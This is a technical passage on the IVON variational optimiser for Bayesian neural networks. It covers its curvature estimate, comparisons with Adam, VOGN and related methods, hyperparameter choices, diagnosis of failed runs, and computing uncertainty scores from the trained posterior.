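Weight noise can also be used to measure curvature. If the loss curves upward along a weight, increasing the weight raises the gradient and decreasing it lowers the gradient. The gradient is therefore correlated with the perturbation θ − m, and the strength of the correlation indicates the curvature. Dividing the product of the two by σ² gives the estimate ĥ. The average of ĥ is exactly the expected second derivative, by the same integration by parts used in the derivation, which *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) calls Stein's identity.

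This estimate needs only the ordinary batch gradient and the random numbers the optimiser has already drawn. Lin, Schmidt and Khan (2020), in *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule*, used this estimate in an Adam-like optimiser to avoid VOGN's per-example gradients. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) has the same main components.

| | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
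| Starting values | g = 0, v = 0 | g = 0, h = h₀, σ = 1/√(λ(h₀ + δ)) |
| Weights for the gradient | θ, the current weights | θ = m + σε |
| Gradient | ĝ at θ | ĝ at θ |
| Running gradient | g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ | g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ |
| New sample for scaling | ĝ² | ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ² |
| Running average for scaling | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ² | h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) |
| Correction for starting at zero | divide g by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ | divide g by 1 − β₁ᵗ |
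| Step | θ ← θ − αg/(√v + ε) | m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ) |
| Standard deviation | none | σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)) |

The steps use the corrected averages. The ε in Adam's step is a small constant, while the ε in IVON's sampled weights is drawn from a standard normal distribution. IVON does not correct h, because h starts at a chosen positive value rather than at zero.

### One step, and why h needs a slow average

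Take one weight with λ = 1000, h = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. Its standard deviation is 1/√(1000 × 0.501), or 0.0447. Suppose the random draw moves the weight up by exactly one standard deviation and the batch gradient there is 0.03. The curvature sample is

ĥ = 0.03 × 0.0447/0.0447² = 0.03/0.0447 = +0.67

If the draw had moved the weight down by the same amount and the batch had again produced a gradient of 0.03, the sample would have been −0.67. The step on the mean would have been almost the same in both cases, about 0.06α downward if this is the first step and m = 0.

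With β₂ = 0.9, the positive sample would raise h from 0.5 to 0.52 and the negative one would lower it to 0.40. With β₂ = 0.999, h would move only to 0.5002 or 0.4988.

A gradient that does not depend on the direction of the perturbation contains no information about curvature. If the curvature is 0.5, moving the weight by one standard deviation changes its gradient by 0.5 × 0.0447, or about 0.022. The rest of the gradient comes from the choice of examples in the batch and from noise in the other weights. If the rest has a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard deviation of ĥ is about 0.98, nearly twice the curvature it estimates.

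A larger λ makes this worse. It narrows the posterior, so the perturbation reveals less about curvature, while the noise from the batch stays the same and gets divided by a smaller σ. With λ = 1,000,000, roughly right for ImageNet, the same gradient of 0.03 gives a sample of +21 or −21. A slow running average is then essential. The table shows the standard deviation that would remain in h, for a true curvature of 0.5 and with σ held fixed:

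| β₂ | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0022 | 0.048 |

Adam's default β₂ of 0.999 would be adequate in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it would leave h with an error about as large as h itself. A slower average reduces this error but depends on its starting value for longer. With β₂ = 0.99999, the starting value h₀ still has 37 per cent of its original weight after 100,000 steps, so IVON's users have to choose it with some care.

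Sampling several sets of weights per step also reduces the noise. Averaging ĥ over four independent samples and batches halves its standard deviation, but it takes four backward passes. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) uses variance reduction, which periodically records the weights and the full-dataset gradient, then corrects each later batch's gradient for the difference between the batch and full-dataset gradients at the recorded weights. The paper's variant of IVON also corrects the curvature estimate this way, using an earlier posterior in place of the recorded weights. The correction is worthwhile only if the reduction in noise justifies the extra passes through the data.

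Some of the noise may be useful. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions* compared IVON with Adam on small fully connected networks by measuring the largest curvature of the loss, adjusted for each optimiser's scaling of the steps. Adam typically trains near the level above which steps on a quadratic loss would diverge, while IVON stayed consistently below it. The paper conjectures that noise and smoothing in both the gradient and the curvature estimate explain the difference.

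### Keeping h + δ positive

IVON's curvature samples are often negative even where the true curvature is positive, so an ordinary running average could push h + δ, and therefore the variance, below zero. Searching for a safe step size at every update can prevent this, but Khan and colleagues found that it takes a lot of computation and is awkward to implement for deep networks.

Lin and colleagues instead added a term to the update, the one with (h − ĥ)² in IVON's table. To see why it works, let s be the current value of h + δ, and let u = (1 − β₂)(h − ĥ)/s. The ordinary running average changes s to s(1 − u), which is negative whenever u is greater than 1. The extra term adds ½su², so the new value is

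s(1 − u + ½u²) = ½s[1 + (1 − u)²]

The square cannot be negative, so h + δ never falls below half its previous value in one step, however extreme the sample. The estimate h can still be negative, but the variance depends on h + δ, not on h alone.

The extra term keeps the update valid, but it doesn't correct an inaccurate curvature sample. With λ = 1,000,000, β₂ = 0.9, h = 0.5 and a curvature sample of −21, the ordinary running average would give h = −1.7. Adding the extra term gives h = +3.0, so a strongly negative sample raises the curvature estimate sixfold.

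Because the extra term is never negative, it also biases h upward. In the setting of the table above, the long-run bias is roughly ½(1 − β₂)λ times the variance of the gradient noise. For λ = 1,000,000 and a noise standard deviation of 0.03, the bias is 0.45 when β₂ = 0.999, which nearly doubles the estimate from the true curvature of 0.5. When β₂ = 0.99999, the bias is only 0.0045. A slow average therefore nearly eliminates the safeguard's bias as well as reducing the noise.

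Lin and colleagues' optimiser updates the mean with the old precision, whereas IVON updates h first and uses the new value. They expect the order of the updates to make little difference in practice.

### Calibration and training time

Shen and colleagues compared the three estimates on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.070 with the squared batch gradient, 0.008 with the average of per-example squares and 0.009 with IVON's estimate. The squared batch gradient's poor result is expected given its bias, but ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so it cannot alone confirm that an overly wide posterior was the cause.

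The other two results are too close to favour either estimate on calibration, at least on this one small network. The case for IVON over VOGN depends on training time. Shen and colleagues compared IVON's training time with AdamW's, and Osawa and colleagues compared VOGN's time per epoch (one pass through the training data) with Adam's.

| Optimiser | Network and data | Time relative to Adam or AdamW |
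|---|---|---|
| VOGN | LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 |
| VOGN | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 |
| VOGN | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.4 |
| VOGN | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.7 |
| IVON | ResNet-20 | about 1.0 |
| IVON | GPT-2, 125 million weights | 1.23 |
| IVON | GPT-2, 355 million weights | 1.19 |

The AlexNet figure is for training with data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and flipped images. The hardware, batch sizes and number of weight samples varied between these experiments, so the table is a rough guide to each optimiser's training time, not a controlled comparison. Still, IVON's extra fifth of training time qualifies the common description of it as needing almost the same compute as Adam. That increase is small for a single experiment but substantial in a large pretraining run.

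*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) attributes most of IVON's extra running time to how its code implements sampling. At each step, the optimiser draws a random number for every weight, loads the perturbed weights into the network, and then restores the means. Better code could reduce this overhead without changing the algorithm.

Sampling also accounts for part of VOGN's extra time. On ImageNet, an epoch took 44 seconds with Adam and 76 with VOGN. Osawa and colleagues also timed a version of VOGN that computes per-example gradients but does not sample weights, and it took 63 seconds. Per-example gradients therefore account for about 19 of the 32 extra seconds, and sampling for most or all of the other 13. IVON avoids computing per-example gradients but still samples weights.

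Between steps, all three optimisers need about as much memory as Adam. Within a step, VOGN needs extra working memory to process per-example gradients. IVON needs the perturbation again after backpropagation, so it has to keep a temporary copy or regenerate it from the random seed.

### Why a private version returns to squared gradients

*DP-IVON-GRADSQ* (Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) adapts IVON to differential privacy, which guarantees that changing any single training example has only a limited effect on the distribution of the trained model. This is usually achieved by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averaging the clipped gradients, and adding Gaussian noise before passing the result to the optimiser.

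That noise interferes badly with IVON's curvature estimate, which multiplies the gradient by ε/σ. With C = 10, a batch of 128 and a noise multiplier of 1, all within the range Jamoussi and colleagues tested, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.078. If λ = 50,000 and h = 0.5, dividing by σ turns this into noise of about 12 in a curvature sample that should average 0.5.

Jamoussi and colleagues therefore use the square of the noisy batch gradient, which does not involve ε/σ. Squaring adds the variance of the privacy noise to the estimate, but that variance is known, so they subtract it and replace any negative result with zero. They leave the rest of IVON unchanged, including the term that keeps h + δ positive.

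Squaring a gradient that is already private uses none of the privacy budget, the limit on how much the training may reveal. Private training already computes individual gradients for clipping, but VOGN's average of their squares would be a second quantity calculated from the private data and would need its own noise.

The change brings back Vadam's bias, and clipping distorts the estimate further. Jamoussi and colleagues describe the result as a stabilised proxy for curvature, not an unbiased estimate. They also multiply it by the effective sample size λ, whereas Khan and colleagues' formula suggests multiplying by the batch size near a minimum. If λ is 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10, and the batch has 128 to 512 images, the posterior would be roughly 10 to 20 times narrower than with VOGN's estimate, before accounting for clipping and δ.

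On CIFAR-10, the private optimiser was competitive with private versions of SGD and Adam when the privacy guarantee was weak, and it appeared best calibrated under weak and moderate guarantees. Under strong guarantees, its accuracy and calibration deteriorated faster than those of the strongest alternative, especially with small batches. Jamoussi and colleagues suspect that subtracting the noise variance causes this. Late in training the gradients are small, so the subtraction often leaves zero, and h gradually decays without any new information about curvature. The experiments did not include a private IVON with the original curvature estimate, so they don't show how much the return to squared gradients helped.

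### Badam and VSGD

Badam has a similar name to Vadam but works differently. Introduced by Kessler, Salas and colleagues (2020) in *Practical Bayesian Neural Networks via Adaptive Optimization Methods*, it trains a network with ordinary Adam and adds uncertainty afterwards using a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose precision comes from the curvature there. Badam estimates this curvature from Adam's statistics instead of computing it directly, and sets each weight's variance to 1/(N√v).

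Badam adds no weight noise during training, so its uncertainty cannot influence where the weights end up. It also builds its posterior from √v, which has the scale of a gradient rather than a curvature, so the posterior depends on each weight's arbitrary units. Kessler and colleagues defend the square root on practical grounds, arguing that it makes the variances more stable and the posterior more conservative. When v is below 1, which is common near the end of training, √v is larger than v, so the root makes the posterior narrower. At v = 10⁻⁶, for example, it makes σ about 32 times smaller.

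Kessler and colleagues compared Badam with Vadam on seven decision problems in which an agent must balance trying uncertain actions against repeating those that have worked. Vadam earned as much reward as Badam on one problem and more on the other six. On a problem based on census data, Vadam achieved 0.65 of the best possible reward and Badam 0.36. Kessler and colleagues suggest that Vadam's repeated weight noise may have encouraged exploration, so the result is not clear evidence of a more accurate posterior. Vadam was harder to train because its performance depended heavily on the initial precision. When they set the least certain weights of an MNIST classifier to zero, Badam lost less accuracy than the other methods, including Vadam.

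VSGD (variational stochastic gradient descent) applies Bayesian inference to gradients instead of weights. *Variational Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Kuzina and colleagues, 2024) treats the true gradient as an unknown quantity and each batch gradient as a noisy observation of it. The optimiser learns how noisy the observations are and how much the true gradient changes between steps. It then combines its previous gradient estimate with the new batch gradient, giving the new gradient less weight when batches are noisy.

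This makes VSGD an Adam-like optimizer with adaptive momentum. Chen and colleagues call their work orthogonal to Vadam and VOGN, and report better results than Adam and SGD on image classification. VSGD produces a single value for each weight, so it provides no posterior over weights from which to sample networks.

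## Setting the hyperparameters and recognising a failed run

An Adam user who switches to IVON has to choose two unfamiliar settings, the effective sample size λ and the Hessian initialisation h₀, and needs a much slower averaging rate β₂ for the curvature estimate. Only some of the usual values for the learning rate, weight decay and clipping carry over. Shen and colleagues used the settings below, all with β₁ = 0.9. N is the number of training examples, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

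| Setting | CIFAR and TinyImageNet ResNets | ImageNet ResNet-50 | GPT-2 pretraining | Fine-tuning on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | N | N = 1,281,167 | about N | about N, larger for very small datasets |
| h₀ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| β₂ | 0.99999 | 0.999995 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Weight decay δ | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
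| Clip radius | none listed | none | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Training length | 200 epochs, batches of 50 | 200 epochs | 100,000 steps, batches of 480 | up to 10 or 15 epochs, batches of 32 |

The values in the first column were tuned on a small network, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and reused unchanged on larger networks and on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. IVON matched or beat SGD's accuracy in nearly every case, so these values are a reasonable starting point for similar image classifiers.

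### Effective sample size as an inverse temperature

The usual choice is λ = N, the size of the training set. The example in team-approx-bayes' *Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON)* (2024), the public code for the optimiser, also uses this value. Language-model training averages the loss over tokens, so N then counts tokens rather than documents.

Since σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), a larger λ narrows the posterior, and any value other than N acts as a temperature. If q could take any shape, the distribution that minimises the variational objective would be proportional to

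exp(−λ[ℓ̄(θ) + ½δ‖θ‖²])

With λ = N, this is the exact Bayesian posterior. Changing λ while holding δ fixed raises that posterior to the power λ/N, which corresponds to a temperature of T = N/λ. For example, λ = 10N gives T = 0.1, which sharpens the posterior as if every training example had occurred ten times.

Small datasets often need this sharpening. The GLUE task RTE has only about 2,500 training examples. With λ = N and h₀ = 1, each weight starts with σ = 0.02, which is as large as the initial weights in many transformers. The same settings give σ = 0.0016 on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples. This probably explains why Shen and colleagues found that a larger λ stabilised short fine-tuning runs and improved their results. But if λ is too large, the posterior collapses towards a single point and sampling from it has little effect.

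### The cold-posterior debate

Researchers have disputed since 2020 whether a correct posterior should need sharpening at all. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from the posteriors of deep networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is much slower than variational training but does not assume a Gaussian. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Lowering T far below 1 improved them significantly, for example with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. This is called the *cold-posterior effect*. It calls variational Bayesian training itself into question, because a more accurate approximation is of little use if the exact posterior predicts badly.

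Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an especially thorough sampling method. The effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, which they identified as the main cause. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the posterior at T = 1 beat both SGD and an ensemble of 50 networks. But they noted that a lower temperature may still help when the test data differ from the training data.

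Augmentation is a plausible cause because the loss no longer corresponds to a likelihood when it is used. Under Bayes' rule, each training example counts once, but augmentation shows the network many altered copies of each photograph, and the model doesn't specify how many observations those copies should count as.

Other causes can produce the same effect. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues reproduced it with each of these three factors alone. Curation matters because datasets such as CIFAR-10 leave out images that annotators found ambiguous. If an image is included only when several people agree on its label, that label carries more evidence than a single observation. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that researchers have struggled to determine when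 it arises.

Izmailov and colleagues' result is good evidence that T = 1 can work well when the likelihood describes the data properly. It is less informative about ordinary image training, where augmentation and curation are common. The experiments also sampled from posteriors without the mean-field restriction, so the best temperature for IVON's Gaussian may differ. It makes sense to start with λ = N, then try larger values and compare the NLL of averaged predictions on validation data.

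Wieczorek and colleagues got very cold posteriors when they tuned IVON for selective prediction. Their λ was 70 times N for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and 100 times N for a larger one on CIFAR-100. For NLVR2, which has about 86,000 training examples, λ was 100 million, more than 1,000 times N. On VQAv2, a much larger set of questions about images, λ was close to N.

### Counting augmented images

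Osawa and colleagues found that data augmentation without any correction made VOGN perform slightly worse than expected and affected its calibration, so they adjusted the effective sample size by multiplying N by a factor based on the augmentations. For CIFAR-10 the factor was 10, because they counted random cropping as five versions of each image (four corners and the centre) and horizontal flipping as two. For ImageNet they used 5, because its crops keep more of the original image.

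This narrows the posterior on CIFAR-10 by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) for the same curvature and damping. Ten crops of one photograph contain much less information than ten photographs, so the factor of 10 is hard to defend as a literal count. Osawa and colleagues describe it as a simple fix that needs more theory, and found that only its order of magnitude matters if one then tunes the prior precision. Shen and colleagues kept λ = N on CIFAR-10 and still obtained an ECE of about 0.01, so IVON does not always need the correction.

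### Hessian initialisation and the noise at the start

Before IVON has estimated any curvature, h₀ and λ determine the weight noise almost entirely. For CIFAR-10, with λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002:

- h₀ = 0.5 gives σ = 1/√(50,000 × 0.5002) = 0.006
- h₀ = 0.001 gives σ = 1/√(50,000 × 0.0012) = 0.13

A common initialisation gives the weights of a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels a standard deviation of about 0.06. The smaller noise is a tenth of that and the larger is twice that, so with the larger noise the network starts out computing mostly noise. Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with twelve values of h₀. Seven of them are shown here, with the starting σ added.

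| h₀ | Starting σ | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 9.9 | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 44.0 | 1.492 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7 | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3 | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7 | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | 92.6 | 0.233 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3 | 0.261 | 0.033 |

Accuracy barely changes between h₀ = 0.1 and h₀ = 5, but ECE varies about sixfold, so tuning h₀ on accuracy alone could easily miss the best-calibrated setting. At h₀ = 0.002, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 31 points because some runs trained and others failed, so the average of 44 per cent isn't typical of either group.

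Learning-rate scaling, as well as the noise, may contribute to these differences. IVON can multiply the learning rate by h₀ + δ, and the CIFAR runs probably used this option, since their learning rate was close to SGD's. With this option, a very small h₀ also shrinks later steps once h has grown.

Comparing σ between problems is easier than comparing h₀ or λ. Wieczorek and colleagues' five transformer runs used very different values of both:

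| Data and model | λ | h₀ | β₂ | Starting σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 3,500,000 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 5,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.9998 | 0.010 |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.002 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 100,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.9999 | 0.004 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 500,000 | 0.02 | 0.99995 | 0.010 |

Across these runs, λ varies by a factor of 200 and h₀ by a factor of 1,000, but the starting σ by only a factor of five. The starting σ in Shen and colleagues' ImageNet run, about 0.004, is in the same range. For a new problem, one can therefore choose λ first, pick a starting σ well below the typical size of the weights, and compute h₀ = 1/(λσ²) − δ.

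In some VOGN runs, Osawa and colleagues limited the early noise by gradually raising the temperature from 0.05 or 0.1 to 1, in addition to using external damping. An earlier version of IVON also had damping, but Shen and colleagues found it unnecessary with suitable values of h₀ and β₂.

### Why the failed run has the best calibration

The run with h₀ = 0.001 has the lowest ECE in the ablation. Its NLL is 2.303, or ln 10, the value for a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of images in each class, so those guesses are right a tenth of the time. The network is calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it is useless for classifying images.

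This failure is easy to see in the NLL. A network that always predicts the label frequencies has an NLL equal to the entropy of those frequencies, computed with natural logarithms. Any trained classifier should have a clearly lower NLL.

One of Shen and colleagues' reported improvements appears to fail this test. They trained a small recurrent network on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. With IVON, the network's accuracy was 68.54 per cent with no variation between runs, its NLL was 0.623 and its Brier score was 0.432. A network that ignored the sentence and always gave the more common label a probability of 0.6854 would have an NLL of 0.623 and a Brier score of 0.431. The IVON-trained network almost certainly learned only how common each label was, yet its ECE of 0.029 was the lowest in the comparison, and its accuracy was higher than that of SGD or AdamW.

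### The averaging rate of the curvature estimate

IVON's curvature samples are noisy, so their running average h needs to change slowly. Shen and colleagues recommend β₂ = 0.99999 and warn that 0.999 or 0.9999 can sometimes make training unstable. Osawa and colleagues could use 0.999 for VOGN because its squared per-example gradients are less noisy.

When h is averaged slowly, its initial value h₀ continues to influence it for many steps. After the 200,000 steps of the CIFAR runs in the first table, h₀ still had 14 per cent of the weight in the average. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on RTE take only about 780 steps, so h₀ keeps more than 99 per cent. Unless the curvature is far above h₀, nearly every weight in the network then ends with the σ the user chose at the start, and the posterior contains little information from the data about which weights are uncertain. Shen and colleagues suggest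 monitoring the statistics of h during training. If its values have hardly spread out from h₀ by the end, a longer run or a somewhat faster average may help.

In theory, β₂ = 1 − ρN/λ, where ρ is the step size of the natural-gradient update. Raising λ above N at the same ρ therefore requires a β₂ even closer to 1. Wieczorek and colleagues did the opposite on CIFAR-100 but still trained a working model with λ = 100N and β₂ = 0.9998. They also clipped the gradients, which may have kept the curvature samples under control. The recommended range is therefore a safe default rather than a strict limit.

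### Learning rate, weight decay and clipping

With the optional rescaling by h₀ + δ, IVON's first steps are about the same size as SGD's at the same learning rate. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest using SGD's learning rate or a slightly higher one for ResNets. In practice, they used 0.2 on CIFAR-10 (0.1 for SGD) and 2.5 on ImageNet (0.5 for SGD). They omit the rescaling when they clip updates, as in GPT-2 training.

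This makes published learning rates easy to misread. Wieczorek and colleagues list a learning rate of 100 for NLVR2 with a clip radius of 0.001. Without rescaling, one step could move a weight by 0.1, which would probably ruin a pretrained model. With rescaling, the largest possible step is 0.00005, so their code presumably rescaled. Anyone copying a learning rate should first check the rescaling option in the code.

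A short learning-rate warm-up followed by cosine or linear decay works well. On GPT-2, decaying to zero gave better results than stopping at a tenth of the initial rate. Longer training and larger batches seem to benefit IVON more than SGD, possibly because they improve the curvature estimate.

Weight decay for ResNets can stay at the value that works for SGD. For transformers, IVON uses a much smaller value than AdamW (0.000001 compared with 0.1 for GPT-2), but the two values are on different scales. AdamW shrinks each weight by the learning rate times the decay, which is 0.00006 of its value per step at the peak rate. IVON also divides by h + δ, so at a learning rate of 0.2 and h = 0.001 it initially shrinks each weight by 0.0002 of its value per step before clipping, about three times as much as AdamW.

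δ also sets the prior, and a weaker prior can increase overfitting. Osawa and colleagues made VOGN's prior variance ten times larger on ImageNet. Validation accuracy rose, but the gap between training and validation accuracy widened from 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points.

Clipping can act at two points in the update. Shen and colleagues clip each weight's scaled gradient, after the division by h + δ, to between −0.001 and 0.001. This caps GPT-2's steps at 0.00015 to 0.0003 per weight, below AdamW's learning rate of 0.0006. At h = 0.001, any gradient larger than about one millionth is clipped, so many weights probably move by equal amounts early in training. This clipping doesn't affect h. In four of their five runs, Wieczorek and colleagues instead limited the norm of the whole gradient before it reached IVON, which also limits the curvature samples.

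### Samples per step

The standard choice is to sample the weights once per step. Drawing more samples improved accuracy and NLL for ResNet-20, with diminishing returns, but it lengthens training unless several GPUs each draw their own sample.

Published VOGN results relied heavily on averaging over multiple weight samples. Osawa and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five samples on each of eight GPUs, and on ImageNet with one sample on each of 128. Someone who uses their other settings on a single GPU with one sample will get much noisier updates.

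"Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles" separates sampling problems from ordinary optimisation problems by first tuning a version of VOGN that computes gradients at the mean weights. Once this version performed about as well as Adam or SGD, sampling was turned on and the prior precision, temperature and number of samples were tuned. This procedure doesn't carry over exactly to IVON, which has no curvature estimate without weight noise. A similar approach is to start with SGD's learning rate and a large h₀, check that the mean network trains normally, and then lower h₀.

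### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance across the current batch. At test time it uses running averages of these statistics instead. Osawa and colleagues used standard batch-normalisation layers with VOGN and found that the layers sped up training. They applied neither weight noise nor weight decay to the layers' own parameters.

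Shen and colleagues report that IVON works less well with batch normalisation layers and leave the reason to future research. Their ImageNet network used filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately. One possible cause is that the layers' running averages come from many differently perturbed networks during IVON training, and may not suit the mean network or any particular sample. Another is that IVON adds noise to the layers' own parameters, which VOGN avoided. No experiment in either paper tests these explanations.

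For a new network, layer normalisation or filter response normalisation is safer than batch normalisation. If a pretrained network contains batch normalisation, it may help to train its normalisation parameters with a separate optimiser and recompute the running averages for each sampled network.

### A test in which IVON usually diverged

The least favourable published result for IVON comes from *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues, September 2026). The paper introduced a way to train Bayesian networks without a learning rate, by passing probability distributions through the network. It compared this method with IVON on a regression problem with one input and 200 data points, using a network of 83 weights. IVON used all the data at every step.

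The hyperparameter search covered eight learning rates, four values of β₂ from 0.9 to 0.9999 and five values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 500 epochs per run. This gives 160 combinations, although the paper also gives the number as 128 and 54. Only 26 combinations reached a training NLL below 1.0, all of them with δ of at least 0.1. With the selected settings, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 newly drawn datasets. On the other six, its median NLL outside the training range was 2.11. DMA never diverged, and its median over all 20 was 0.79.

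The search did not include h₀, the setting most likely to matter. Herbrich and colleagues list only the learning rate, β₂ and δ as IVON's hyperparameters, and give no value for h₀ or λ. If λ was 200, the starting σ at the smallest δ could have been anywhere from 0.07 (h₀ = 1) to 0.7 (h₀ = 0.01) within the usual range of h₀. The weights that generated the data had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so noise at the upper end would have been larger than the typical weight.

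A small h₀ would also explain why only large values of δ worked, since δ was the only setting in the search that directly reduced the starting noise. But δ is also the weight decay, and a δ of about 0.02 would have matched the true spread of the weights. At 0.1, the prior pulled the weights towards zero five times too strongly.

The values of β₂ were also unsuitable. The search stopped at 0.9999, which Shen and colleagues consider potentially unstable. Yet with one step per epoch, that setting left h₀ with 95 per cent of its weight after 500 steps. A higher β₂ would have made the unreported h₀ matter even more, while a lower one would have made h noisier. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON's curvature estimate as an average of squared gradients, which is Vadam's method, so their implementation may have differed from the published algorithm.

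The test is therefore weak evidence about IVON with recommended settings, but it does show that IVON can be fragile on a tiny problem with few steps, and that settings chosen on one dataset may fail on others. On the dataset used for tuning, IVON scored −0.40 outside the training range after 2,000 epochs, better than DMA's 0.54, so there was no sign of the later failures in that result. Running several seeds before choosing a configuration would have exposed the problem.

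### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Comparing the mean network with the average of sampled networks on validation data helps diagnose most problems. In the h₀ ablation, the averaged predictions at h₀ = 5 had an ECE of 0.033 and an NLL of 0.261, close to the mean network's 0.034 and 0.256 at h₀ = 0.5. The posterior at h₀ = 5 was therefore probably too narrow to add much.

On TinyImageNet, by contrast, averaging 64 sampled ResNet-20 networks raised ECE from 0.020 to 0.060 and left accuracy at about 51 per cent. Averaging usually lowers confidence, so these predictions were probably underconfident. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy before changing any settings would show whether they were.

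| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies, in the order to try them |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence: the loss explodes or becomes undefined | Starting σ too large for the weights; β₂ too low; steps too large | Raise h₀; move β₂ towards 0.99999; lower the learning rate or clip; on a small dataset, raise λ |
| NLL stays near the entropy of the label frequencies, often with a very low ECE | Noise has drowned the weights from the start | Raise h₀ until the starting σ is a small fraction of the weights |
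| Some seeds train and others fail | Settings close to the edge of stability | Raise h₀; use more samples per step; judge each seed separately |
| Posterior too narrow to matter: averaged predictions almost match those of the mean network | λ or h₀ too large | Lower λ towards N; lower h₀; if h has barely moved from h₀, train for longer |
| Underconfidence: mean confidence is below accuracy, and averaging makes the gap larger | Posterior too wide; heavy augmentation with λ = N; network too small for the task | Raise h₀; raise λ, by up to about ten times with heavy augmentation; try a larger network |

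## Getting predictions and uncertainty scores from the trained posterior

A variational optimiser finishes with a mean m and a curvature estimate h for every weight. An ordinary checkpoint contains only the network's weights, which here are the means. To sample later, the user must also save h, or the standard deviations σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)). Posterior averaging then takes five steps:

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for every weight and set θ = m + σε.
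2. Run the network with weights θ and apply the softmax to its class scores.
3. Repeat until there are M vectors of probabilities.
4. Average the M vectors.
5. Answer with the class that has the highest average probability, and compute a confidence or uncertainty score.

The average has to be taken over the networks' probabilities, after the softmax. Suppose two sampled networks classify an input as A or B, and A's score is 6 points higher than B's in one network and 2 points lower in the other. Their probabilities for A are 0.998 and 0.119, which average to 0.56. Averaging the scores first gives A a lead of 2 points and a probability of 0.88, which hides most of the disagreement between the networks.

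### Which score to use

Suppose four sampled networks answer two yes-or-no questions. Their probabilities for "yes" are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50 on the first question, and 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78 on the second.

| Score | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.80, 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest average probability) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.13 bits | 0.001 bits |
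| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Confidence is the right score to report to a person or to weigh against the harm of a mistake, because it is the quantity calibration describes. It is also a good default for abstention. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) found in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* that confidence consistently beat entropy for deciding which questions to answer. This is probably because abstention depends only on whether the top answer is right, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other answers. With two classes, confidence and entropy rank inputs identically.

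The score in the last row of the table, proposed in the same paper, is the chosen answer's average probability across samples minus the standard deviation of that probability. The subtraction doesn't change which answer is chosen, but an answer on which the samples disagree needs a higher average to pass the threshold. If the sampled probabilities are roughly Gaussian, about 84 per cent of them lie above this score.

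The subtraction raised coverage at 0.5 per cent risk on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images, by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points for each of three models. On the smaller NLVR2, it raised coverage by about 5 points for both models tested, though coverage at such a strict limit is noisy on a small dataset. At 5 per cent risk, neither score was clearly better. The subtraction also makes the score systematically too low to serve as a probability, so Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues used the plain average to measure calibration.

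Mutual information is useful for decisions that depend on what more data could resolve, such as which examples to label next. Estimating it takes more samples than estimating confidence. To a second-order approximation, M samples recover a fraction (M − 1)/M of its full value, so two samples give about half. Values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of samples.

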